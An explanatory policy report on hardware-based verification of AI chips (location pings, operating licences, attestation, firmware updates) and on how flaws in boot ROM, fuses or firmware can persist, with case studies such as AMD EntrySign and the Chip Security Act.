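# Updatable firmware, replaceable cryptography and separate modules as protection against permanent flaws in AI chip verification

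## What are chip verification mechanisms, and how can a flaw in one become permanent?

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Training an advanced model takes thousands of accelerators, and only a few firms can design or manufacture them, which makes the chips a convenient place to apply rules about AI. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, applies this reasoning to international agreements. Rival states may have no intermediary they all trust to inspect their AI programmes, but they might accept a device whose design they can all inspect.

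A verification mechanism is a function on or beside a chip that lets an outside party check a claim about the chip, such as its location or workload, or that enforces a rule on it. AI chips stay in service for years, and part of each one cannot be changed after manufacture. If a mechanism depends on an unchangeable part that has a flaw, the flaw lasts as long as the chip. Proposals to avoid this try to keep the mechanism, or its components most likely to fail, replaceable after sale.

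### Three kinds of mechanism

Location verification has the most immediate political backing. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. If a chip registered in Singapore were actually in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a Singapore landmark over fibre would take at least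 26 milliseconds to arrive, counting from when the landmark sent its message.

Slow networks can make a chip look farther from the landmark than it is, but never nearer. The remaining way to fake a nearby location is to have another device near the landmark answer in the chip's place. To guard against this, the chip signs its reply with a secret that exists nowhere else.

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs to keep working. A regulator might issue licences that last a month and withhold the next one from an owner who has broken an agreement. Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware could add this requirement to accelerators already in use, and that regulators could make each renewal depend on evidence that the owner has followed the rules.

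One form of such evidence is an attestation, a statement signed by a chip about its identity and the firmware or software it is running. A developer who has promised not to train models above a certain size could use attestations to show an inspector which training program ran on which machines, without handing over the model. Petrie and Aarne report that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are building records of this kind using the security features of existing processors. Their own proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), adds a small, auditable "guarantee processor" that monitors an accelerator and checks that its use follows set rules. An enclosure around the hardware would reveal tampering or, in the stricter version, respond to it by disabling the accelerator.

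### Signatures, hashes and keys

All of these mechanisms rely on digital signatures. A signer holds two linked numbers, a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. Signers usually sign a hash of the message, which is a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, computed from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. The chip stores its own private key and uses it to sign ping replies and attestations. The manufacturer holds the key for signing firmware, and a regulator holds the key for signing licences. A thief who extracts a chip's key can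 use any computer next to the landmark to answer pings while the real chip runs in another country.

### The layers of a chip

The lowest layer is the circuitry, the transistors and wiring that the factory prints onto silicon using stencils called masks. Correcting a flaw in the circuitry requires new masks and new chips. This layer also includes the boot ROM, which holds the first code a chip runs when it powers on. The factory writes that code into the silicon, so nobody, including the manufacturer, can change it afterwards. The boot ROM code usually checks the signature on the next piece of code, then loads it.

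Fuses, which are on-chip memory bits that can be written once and never reset, allow a little more change. Manufacturers use them for information that differs between chips or is settled only after the design is final, such as a hash of the public key that firmware signatures have to match, a secret from which the chip derives its own private key, or the oldest firmware version the chip will load. A fuse that is still blank can be written years after the chip is sold.

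Firmware is low-level code that runs a device's own controllers, and the manufacturer can usually replace it after sale. An accelerator contains several components with their own firmware, and some of these components come from different manufacturers. Secure boot and rollback protection normally guard the firmware. Secure boot lets the chip run only firmware with a valid signature from an approved key. Rollback protection stops the chip from loading firmware older than a recorded minimum version, so an attacker cannot reinstall an old release with a known vulnerability. Software is the top layer and the easiest to change. It includes the programs on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators, and Petrie and Aarne point out that whoever controls the machine can easily modify or replace it.

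The parts of a chip that are hardest to repair are also the hardest to attack, by design. Every security check depends on an earlier one having worked. This chain starts at the root of trust, a component that nothing else checks, which is commonly the boot ROM. If the boot ROM's contents could change, an attacker could delete the signature check and defeat secure boot.

Suppose the signature check in the boot ROM has a bug that lets a malformed signature pass as valid. The manufacturer can release corrected firmware, but that does not stop an attacker who has the chip in hand, because the boot ROM runs before any firmware does. The attacker supplies altered firmware with a malformed signature, and the boot ROM loads it instead of the manufacturer's version. The chip may then sign false reports about its workload with its own genuine key. An ordinary update could have repaired the bug if it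 had been in the firmware that reads the expiry date on an operating licence.

Attackers can also produce such a failure physically. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment of the signature check. If the device has no protection against glitches, the check can wrongly pass. The code may contain no error, but the hardware lacks a safeguard, and firmware that loads after the check cannot supply it in time.

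### How long a flawed generation stays in use

A flaw in silicon is permanent for the individual chip, but it remains in the world's stock of chips only until sound chips displace the flawed ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate how long this takes for a related problem, adding new verification hardware to accelerators that lack it. Both problems require redesigning the chips and then waiting until the old ones no longer matter.

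They suggest the redesign might take 1 to 4 years across all leading designs, but call this a rough estimate. Nvidia does not publish its engineering timetables, so they rely mainly on reports that a major change of architecture takes about three years from design to rollout. The estimate counts from when the manufacturer begins working on the change, so it excludes any months spent finding the flaw or arguing about whether it is serious. A small correction to an existing circuit might well be faster than a new guarantee processor.

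The wait is 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of the new generation. This figure is based on the research institute Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's installed computing power, and it depends on rapid growth. Old chips lose their role at the frontier largely because new ones outnumber and outperform them. Today's chips will make up an eighth of installed computing power in three years if the total doubles every year, or in six years if it doubles every two. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect a longer wait if growth slows.

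Together the two parts give 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a designer began correcting a boot ROM flaw in January 2027, flawed chips would still be doing frontier work until some time between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. The estimate covers only how long old chips stay useful for developing the most advanced models, and they will run other workloads long afterwards. It also assumes that owners can buy replacements. Buyers under export controls, whom verifiers most want to watch, may be unable to do so and will then keep their old chips longer.

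### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The main American proposal to require verification mechanisms is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to have some means of detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 has longer deadlines than a version from May 2025. Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. In June, Representative Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding the Chip Security Act to the House version of that bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

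Huizenga's text gives the Commerce Department four options, which it may vary by region and by company:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations, here meaning a firm's formal statements, by an American or otherwise reliable company that keeps continuous control of the chips
- ping-based location verification, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

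Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations, and one year to issue a final rule and impose the requirement. Within two years, and then every year for three more years, it would assess whether the mechanisms need improving.

The text would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. The required mechanism would therefore probably be implemented in software and firmware, which manufacturers can correct, but it would inherit any weaknesses in the underlying silicon. The final rule may allow owners "reasonable time" to repair a mechanism that fails. Improvements are slower, because Commerce may take up to two years after an assessment to require a better mechanism, and the duty applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred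 within a foreign country. A chip already in a foreign data centre would keep its original mechanism while it stayed there, unless its maker chose to update it.

The wording on how strong the mechanism must be has also changed. The March version that Rehman quotes required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga's version requires it to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations.

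The final wording is still open. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*), and Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) compares that version with the Senate Armed Services Committee's. Beijing had already objected to the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the bill, calling the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the addition of all three. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose consent the plan needed, and expected the compromise text within days. It does not appear to have come out by 5 December.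 The Act will not be binding until Congress passes it and the president signs it.

The bill's feasibility is also disputed. The chip industry has opposed it, and Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, lengthened the deadlines. But according to Newsroom America, which summarised an MIT Technology Review report in November, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a backer of the Act, that its tracking requirements were technically feasible. This account is second-hand, but Nvidia's later conduct is consistent with it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia Requires Emerging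 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and judges location partly by signal delay. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

The fullest independent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. It judges location-verification methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three writers, told Tavenner that only ping-based verification and physical inspection met all four tests. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

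CSET's assessment is favourable, with large reservations. It expects the system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, and it calls the system's own cost "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that the method's significant shortcomings have had too little attention. One of these is accuracy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but not from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. CSET recommends that regulators let companies try different methods before mandating any. A trial period would be a good time to discover flaws, but CSET's four tests do not include whether a method can be repaired after deployment.

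### Three ways to keep a mechanism repairable

One protection is to keep the mechanism's rules in firmware, where a signed update can correct them. Whoever can sign updates can also remove a rule or add a hidden one, so the parties have to agree on who signs. China is unlikely to accept an American manufacturer as the only signer. Its regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged backdoors in the company's chips, which Nvidia denied.

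Cryptographic agility, the ability to replace a system's keys and algorithms without replacing the system, guards against a stolen signing key or a mathematical advance that breaks a signature scheme. The chip needs a way to check that a new key is legitimate. If it only checks for a signature made with the old key, a thief who has the old key can install a new one too, so the designers have to find another way to authorize the change.

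The mechanism can also go on a separate module, such as a network card or a plug-in guarantee processor, which technicians can replace without removing the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne expect hardware added this way to be ready sooner than hardware built into the accelerator, but they warn that an attacker may find it easier to detach. A verifier would need to know that the replacement module is genuine and that the accelerator is not running without it.

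## How are rules held in firmware changed, and how can the change be enforced?

Changing a rule held in firmware means getting chips to run a different firmware file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of firmware that could stop a chip from training a model when more than 16 accelerators share the work. If owners learned to disguise one large cluster as several small ones, engineers could write a better rule and release it without changing the hardware. The update would still have to be enforced on chips whose owners prefer the old rule.

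### From source code to installed firmware

To make an update, engineers correct and test the firmware's source code and compile it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the chip will run. They give the binary a version number, and whoever holds the manufacturer's private key signs its hash. Every chip that trusts the key will then accept the file, so signing is the manufacturer's last chance to stop a faulty update.

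Because the chip checks the signature on a firmware update, the delivery route does not have to be secure. A customer can download the file from the manufacturer or copy it from an untrusted memory stick.

Installation takes more work. Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* describes the procedure for the DGX H100, Nvidia's server with eight H100 GPUs (graphics processing units). The operator first stops all work on the GPUs. An update tool then compares the installed versions with those in the new package and sends the package to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that manages the server's hardware. The controller writes the new firmware to the components on the GPU tray. The operator waits for a background copy to finish, restarts the server and runs the comparison again. The main components take about 90 minutes and the network adapters another 30. Nvidia warns that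 a heavy workload during the update can leave a component unusable.

New firmware takes effect only after a restart, and Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* lists the kind of restart each component requires. For the GPU tray, the operator has to turn the server off and on again. For the controller that the security checks depend on, the operator has to disconnect the server from mains power. An owner who is training a model on thousands of accelerators therefore has a commercial reason to postpone an update, even with nothing to hide.

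### The checks at start-up

Nvidia has published only an outline of how the H100 checks its firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They intercepted traffic between the chip and its software and compared it with Nvidia's patents and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer.

Some boards have a Microchip controller outside the GPU that serves as a root of trust. The controller first checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, a small processor inside the GPU. That processor's boot ROM then checks the same firmware, so an attacker has to defeat both checks to load an altered version.

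The security processor also protects the GPU System Processor, which initialises the GPU and manages its resources. The system processor's firmware usually arrives as two files inside Nvidia's driver, the program that runs on the server's ordinary processor and operates the GPU. At start-up, the driver copies both files into memory and sends the security processor the first file's location, hash, public keys and signatures. The security processor copies that file and checks Nvidia's signature before letting the code run. That code then checks and starts the second file.

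A rule in the system processor's firmware is fairly easy to change, since a new driver includes new firmware. But someone could install an old driver, whose firmware also has a genuine signature, and only rollback protection can stop that firmware from running.

Suppose the minimum firmware version a chip accepts is 5, version 6 has a security hole, and version 7 fixes it. An owner who has installed version 7 can still install version 6 as long as the minimum remains 5. The update therefore also has to raise the minimum to 7, usually by writing fuses. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, notes that chips that skipped version 6 are also at risk, because their owners can install it later to exploit the hole. Petrie wants owners to prove by attestation that the minimum has risen.

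The H100 has rollback protection, but it is unclear how much of the firmware it covers. An Nvidia product brief that Petrie quotes attributes the protection to the external controller, which checks the firmware stored on the GPU board. The loading sequence that Gu and colleagues describe for the system processor's firmware includes signature checks but no comparison of versions. Nvidia may compare versions at a point that outsiders cannot observe, and anyone who wanted to put a rule in that firmware would need to find out whether it does.

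### Recovering from a failed update

The American standards agency NIST groups firmware defences under protection, detection and recovery. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) set out the scheme in draft, and NIST published the final version as SP 800-193 in May 2018. Protection keeps the firmware and its critical data intact, for instance by checking that an update is authentic. Detection finds corruption that protection failed to prevent. Recovery restores a sound version after detection or when an authorised person forces it.

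Recovery from a failed update normally needs a spare copy of the firmware, but rollback protection can stop the chip from loading it. Suppose a chip raises its minimum version to 7 and version 7 then fails to start. If the spare copy is version 6, the chip will reject it and the accelerator will be unusable. A safer order is to install version 7, restart, confirm that it works, replace the spare copy and only then raise the minimum. The chip can still load version 6 until the minimum is raised, so the verifier should not count the update as complete before then.

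The NIST scheme mainly protects owners from intruders who want to plant malware or destroy a machine. In chip verification, the attacker may be the owner, who could trigger a recovery to return to a firmware version with a flaw they can exploit. Recovery copies therefore need the same version check as any other firmware.

### When voluntary updates are enough

The simplest way to deploy an update is to publish it and let owners install it when they like. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough if the chip only has to provide attestations, because each attestation identifies the rules it covers. An H100's attestation report, for example, has room for 64 measurements, including hashes of firmware and settings, which a verifier compares with reference values from Nvidia. An owner who keeps old firmware cannot pass it off as new. The verifier can disregard claims from chips running outdated firmware,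 and an owner who wants to be believed will then have to update.

Voluntary updates fail when the rule restricts the owner. If version 7 closes a loophole that permits forbidden training runs, an owner who wants such runs will stay on version 6. The attestations may reveal the refusal, but the chip will go on training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the owner can also block a command to stop, because the owner controls what information reaches the device. An expiring licence avoids this weakness, because a chip that receives no messages stops when its licence runs out.

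### Operating licences delivered as firmware

Petrie's 2024 design would add such licences to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing the identity of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work). The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is just under seven days of use at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for such a chip.

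After secure boot, the chip searches its memory for an unused licence. It checks that the licence contains the chip's identity, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance of clock cycles is reasonable, and that the signature is valid under the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. If all four checks pass, the chip records the serial number as used and starts work. It subtracts clock cycles from the allowance as it runs, then halts at zero and looks for another licence. Without one, it performs no computations.

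Petrie lists the hardware features this needs and rates their importance:

| Hardware feature | What it guards against | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signature check and rollback protection | Altered firmware, or older firmware without the licence check | High |
| Memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite | Using one licence repeatedly or on many chips | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
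| Attestation of the minimum version and of licence use | Keeping old firmware available, or saving up licences | Medium |
| Several separate usage meters | Tampering with a single meter | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Physical attacks on the chip | Medium |

Nvidia's product brief implies that the H100 has both of the features that Petrie rates high. It is less certain that the chip has enough space to record used licences. The most secure place to record them is in spare fuses, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds. If each licence used one fuse and a chip had 100 to spare, weekly licences would exhaust them in under two years, while 90-day licences would last almost 25. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because in this design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. Alternatively, the chip could generate a request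 containing a random number at every start and wait for the regulator to sign it. That needs no record of past licences, but an owner then cannot restart a chip without contacting the regulator.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but cautioned that the details of the chips are not public. The first installation is also difficult, because a chip already in service has no licence requirement that could force its owner to accept the update. Petrie suggests compelling owners by law where possible, and otherwise making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export applications.

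### Licences that force an update

Petrie's licences could switch a chip off, but they did not distinguish between firmware versions. Petrie and Aarne have each licence specify the minimum firmware version it will work with.

Suppose a chip is running version 12 when the manufacturer releases version 13 to fix a security flaw. From that day, the regulator issues only licences that require version 13 or later. The chip continues to run version 12 until its current licence expires. It then rejects the new licence because its version is too low, and stops working. The owner has to install version 13 to get it working again.

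None of this requires an internet connection. Many sensitive data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no link to outside networks, but a technician can carry in the update and the licences on a drive. Petrie and Aarne also suggest data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only. Licences could then arrive automatically, and no information about the owner's models could leave by the same path.

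The regulator can make an old firmware version unusable, but only the manufacturer can write its replacement. If the manufacturer is slow, the regulator has to choose between leaving the flawed version in use and stopping every chip that runs it. A licence or an update could also require signatures from at least k of n designated parties (k-of-n approval).

Until the owner installs version 13, version 12 performs the check that is meant to force the upgrade. If the flaw in version 12 lets the owner skip licence checks, the new minimum version has no effect.

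### A security module, and what exists today

One way to enforce firmware updates is to have separate hardware check the firmware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless the chip's firmware was valid and up to date, so once a patch existed, users "would have no choice but to update". Where the rules required an operating licence, the module would also check that it was current. A module without a network connection would still need recent, signed evidence of which firmware version is current, and a licence that states the minimum allowed version could supply it.

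CNAS estimated that leading firms could build the necessary hardware security in 18 months to four years. It recommended starting before then with firmware licences on chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling, then making later hardware tamper-evident and eventually tamper-proof. On that estimate, firms that began in January 2024, when CNAS published, would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028.

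There is no sign so far of a working firmware licensing system for AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 proposed mechanisms in April and listed hardware-enforced licensing and off-switches among those that still need research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The most similar commercial product is Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay. It suggests that licence checks can work in ordinary commerce, but it did not have to withstand a government trying to break them. Research has since moved towards designs that need new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the silicon, because a physical attack on a single point might defeat licensing enforced in firmware.

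Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which it plans to require some overseas cloud firms to use, provides part of the attestation. The service uses a program that Nvidia describes as read-only, installed on the customer's server, and checks each supported GPU's firmware and settings against reference values daily or on demand. These integrity checks work on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the H100's generation, although the H100 can produce attestation reports. Before the launch, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company was looking at options for older chips.

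The service cannot force a firmware update. "There is no kill switch," Nvidia told CNBC in a statement carried by Vietnam Star. A verifier with access to the service's results could learn that a Blackwell chip has outdated firmware, but the chip would keep working.

### How long a flaw stays usable

With enforced updates, an owner can exploit a known flaw until the manufacturer has written a patch, the approvers have approved it and the owner's current licence has expired. Suppose writing the patch takes 30 days, approval takes 14 and licences last 90. An owner who renewed just before approval can run the old firmware for another 90 days, so the longest exposure is 30 + 14 + 90 = 134 days after the flaw is discovered. If renewals are evenly spread, owners have an average of 45 days left on their licences at approval, so the average exposure is 30 + 14 + 45 = 89 days. Both figures assume that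 owners delay updating as long as they can.

Shorter licences reduce the exposure but increase the work and the danger from an outage. The table uses the same 44 days for patching and approval. The outage column assumes that nobody can renew for a week and that owners have no spare licences.

| Licence length | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Chips stopped by a 7-day outage | Licences per year for 100,000 chips |
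|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 134 days | 89 days | 8% | about 406,000 |
| 30 days | 74 days | 59 days | 23% | about 1.2 million |
| 7 days | 51 days | 47.5 days | 100% | about 5.2 million |

The number of licences matters little where delivery is automatic, but a site that brings them in by hand would have to do so every week. An outage is a more serious problem, because with seven-day licences, a cyberattack that disabled the licensing service for a week would stop every chip in the system. An owner can ignore an update for as long as the chip can run without contacting the regulator, so licences that protect against longer outages also allow longer delays in updating. Fourteen-day licences that owners renew weekly would give everyone at least a week's reserve, but would raise the longest exposure from 51 days to 58.

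A milder penalty would make an outage less damaging. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of halting. That is far too slow to train a large model, but it may be enough to keep the machine manageable while its owner waits for a licence.

The regulator could also leave the normal length at 90 days and shorten renewals only when someone finds a flaw. If every licence issued after the discovery expires by day 44, when the patch is due, the last of the older licences runs out on day 90. The longest exposure falls from 134 days to 90 and the average from 89 to about 56. But sudden short renewals would alert every owner to the flaw weeks before the patch was ready.

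All these figures assume that owners don't save up licences. A spare 90-day licence from before the change would still work with the old firmware, extending the longest exposure from 134 days to 224. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licences, they demand an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. The figures also assume that licences expire on a date, which requires the chip to have a secure clock. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the chip counts cycles instead, an owner can leave it idle and save the allowance for later.

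### Updates that do harm

A secure update system can deliver the vendor's mistakes as well as its repairs. In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. In March it published a developer driver that removed the limit in some configurations, because, it said, the driver inadvertently included code meant for internal development. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it and it still worked on the cards. Cards shipped from mid-May required a newer driver that restored the limit.

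The faulty driver was a genuine Nvidia release, so nobody had to break the cryptography. An operating licence with a minimum version might not have helped either. If a manufacturer accidentally signs firmware that omits the licence check, that firmware will run without a licence. Rollback protection would block it only on chips whose minimum version had already been raised, and owners who liked the mistake would avoid raising it. This is a strong argument for CNAS's approach of checking versions in a module outside the firmware it controls. It also supports Petrie's recommendation that outside auditors examine licensing firmware before release, since manufacturers may prioritise keeping costs low and not disturbing customers.

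The opposite mistake is an update that stops machines that should be working. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon software on Windows computers. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so its failure crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the file had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could receive the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

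CrowdStrike's automatic checks missed the error in the Falcon file, and the company sent the file to all its customers without trying it on a small group first. It later introduced staged releases for such files. Falcon is software, and deleting the one file was enough to repair it. A similar error in accelerator firmware could be harder to undo, particularly if the chip had already raised its minimum firmware version and would no longer accept the previous release.

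Staged releases are also possible with operating licences, but they take time. A regulator could keep issuing licences that accept the old firmware while volunteers run the new version, and raise the minimum firmware version only if the volunteers' chips keep working. A ten-day trial would lengthen the longest exposure from 134 days to 144 with 90-day licences, and from 51 days to 61 with seven-day licences. If attackers were already using the flaw, the regulator might have to skip the trial and risk stopping every chip at once.

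## Which flaws can an update repair, and which can it not?

An update can replace a rule or the firmware that applies it, but even a prompt, well-tested update cannot rewrite the boot ROM, reset a fuse or add a sensor. It can sometimes limit the harm from a fault in those parts.

| Where the fault lies | What an update does | Example in chip verification |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Repairs it, if the chip already records what the new rule needs | A limit on training counts 16-bit arithmetic, so owners switch to 8-bit |
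| The firmware | Repairs it, once the chip refuses the old version | A bug lets the owner alter the chip's reply to a location ping |
| The boot ROM | Usually nothing, but it can sometimes block access to the flaw | The first signature check accepts altered firmware |
| A secret in fuses | Stops further leaks, but cannot make a copied secret private again | A thief copies the secret behind the chip's signing key |
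| A measurement the hardware never takes | Nothing, or provides a rough substitute | The chip has no clock that runs while the power is off, so it cannot tell when a licence should expire |
| Physical exposure | Makes some attacks harder | The owner can open the server and disturb the chip's power supply |

### Rules and firmware

A bad rule is the easiest flaw to correct. Suppose an agreement limits the arithmetic in a training run, but the firmware counts only 16-bit operations. Owners could avoid the limit by training with 8-bit numbers. If the hardware also has a counter for 8-bit operations, engineers can add its count to the total in the next release. If it has no such counter, new firmware may not help, because the measurement is missing.

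Engineers can also repair firmware bugs, but the repair may take a long time to arrive. Most server makers build their start-up firmware from an open-source project called EDK II. In 2026 its developers learned of a serious flaw in the code that starts a server over a network. Google's researchers showed in the laboratory that the flaw could defeat secure boot. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), the project adopted a fix on 15 October, and the server maker HPE's corrected firmware dates from 11 to 13 November. Other makers are still releasing theirs model by model. Anthropic, which helped to patch the flaw, says in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines.

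Google had found the flaw in May, so about 150 days passed before the source code was correct. If an accelerator patch took that long, approval took another 14 days and operating licences lasted 90 days, an owner could exploit the flaw for up to 150 + 14 + 90 = 254 days. If the patch took 30 days, the maximum would be 134 days.

### Missing measurements, leaked secrets and physical attacks

Firmware can use only the signals that the hardware produces. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists secure meters, real-time clocks and secure power sources among the components that verification mechanisms may use. A firmware update cannot add a clock to a chip that lacks one. At best, it could make the chip request the time from a trusted server at each startup.

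A missing check is easier to remedy than a missing sensor, as long as a more trusted part of the system can perform the check. Arm's Mali graphics processors, which are common in phones, contain a small controller that loads its firmware without checking a signature. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) proposes having the phone's secure monitor, the most privileged software on its main processor, check the firmware's signature and version before it loads. This needs no new hardware. In an emulated prototype, the check took 1.34 milliseconds on average and blocked altered firmware. However, Hasan assumes that the attacker cannot corrupt the monitor and has no physical access to the device, whereas an accelerator's owner always has physical access.

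A leaked secret is harder to repair. An update can close the hole it leaked through, but the thief still has the copy. *CWE-1329*, an entry in the public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses kept by the American non-profit MITRE, covers components that nobody can update. One of its examples is a chip whose test port relies on a key built into the circuit design. If that key leaks, the owner has to replace the device. The corrected design keeps the key in a register that can accept a new one.

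A stolen secret does much more damage when many devices share it. MITRE's *TID-220* describes a security chip in Siemens S7-1500 industrial controllers that held the same cryptographic material in every device, so breaking one controller endangered the whole product line. If each accelerator has its own secret, someone who steals it can impersonate only that accelerator, and the verifier can stop accepting its key.

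Updates offer some protection against physical attacks. Firmware can repeat an important check and halt if the two results differ, so one well-timed disturbance to the power supply may no longer be enough to defeat the check. But firmware cannot repeat a check that the boot ROM has already made, and it cannot put the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues think that the protection may have to withstand attackers with the resources of a state. Protection that strong has to be built into the hardware before sale.

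### How AMD repaired a flawed signature check

In February 2025 AMD and Google disclosed EntrySign, a flaw that seemed permanent. It involved microcode, the internal instructions a processor uses to carry out its more complex operations. AMD can correct many hardware bugs by sending out new microcode, and the processor checks AMD's signature before accepting it. The check used an unsuitable cryptographic function, so an attacker with administrator rights could get the processor to accept forged microcode. AMD located the fault in the loader in the processor's ROM. The flaw affected five generations of processors, from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

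Updates could still mitigate the flaw because AMD's processors contain a separate Secure Processor, which is active before the main cores can load microcode. According to Google's account, quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), AMD changed the checking routine to use a secure hash function and updated the Secure Processor so that the new routine is in place before the main cores can try to install forged microcode. Forged microcode also disappears when the machine loses power, according to TechSpot, so a restart removes anything an attacker has already loaded.

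This was possible only because AMD had left itself a way to override the routine in ROM and the Secure Processor's own start-up checks were sound. If AMD had made the same mistake in the code that starts the Secure Processor, there would have been no earlier layer from which to correct it.

The old routine is presumably still in the ROM, so the processor needs the correction again every time it starts. An owner might bring the flaw back by reinstalling old start-up firmware. AMD addresses this with attestation, which lets a customer who rents a protected virtual machine check the processor's report to see whether the fix is active. A chip verifier could make the same check, but the report would not stop the owner from running the old firmware.

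The repair was also slow and uneven. AMD sent most of its server fixes to manufacturers in mid-December 2024, but planned to send one for its newest server processors in April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug* explains that every motherboard maker had to add the new code to its own firmware and test it on each model. When the article appeared, only MSI had done so for Zen 5, and only for some boards.

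More than a year later, old firmware was still blocking repairs. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a notice for users of the Linux-based operating system, says that an operating-system update cannot complete the repair. Processors that still have the old start-up firmware cannot verify the new signature format, so they cannot load newer microcode. Updated versions of Ubuntu give them the last compatible release, from October 2025, so owners who have not updated the firmware will also miss later microcode repairs.

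The layered checks in Nvidia's H100 might allow a similar repair. An update to the security processor could probably correct a mistake in how it checks the system processor's firmware. A flaw in the security processor's own boot ROM would be more serious, because the only earlier check is an external controller. Only some boards have one, and an owner can interfere with it more easily because it is outside the GPU.

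### Boot ROM flaws that needed new chips

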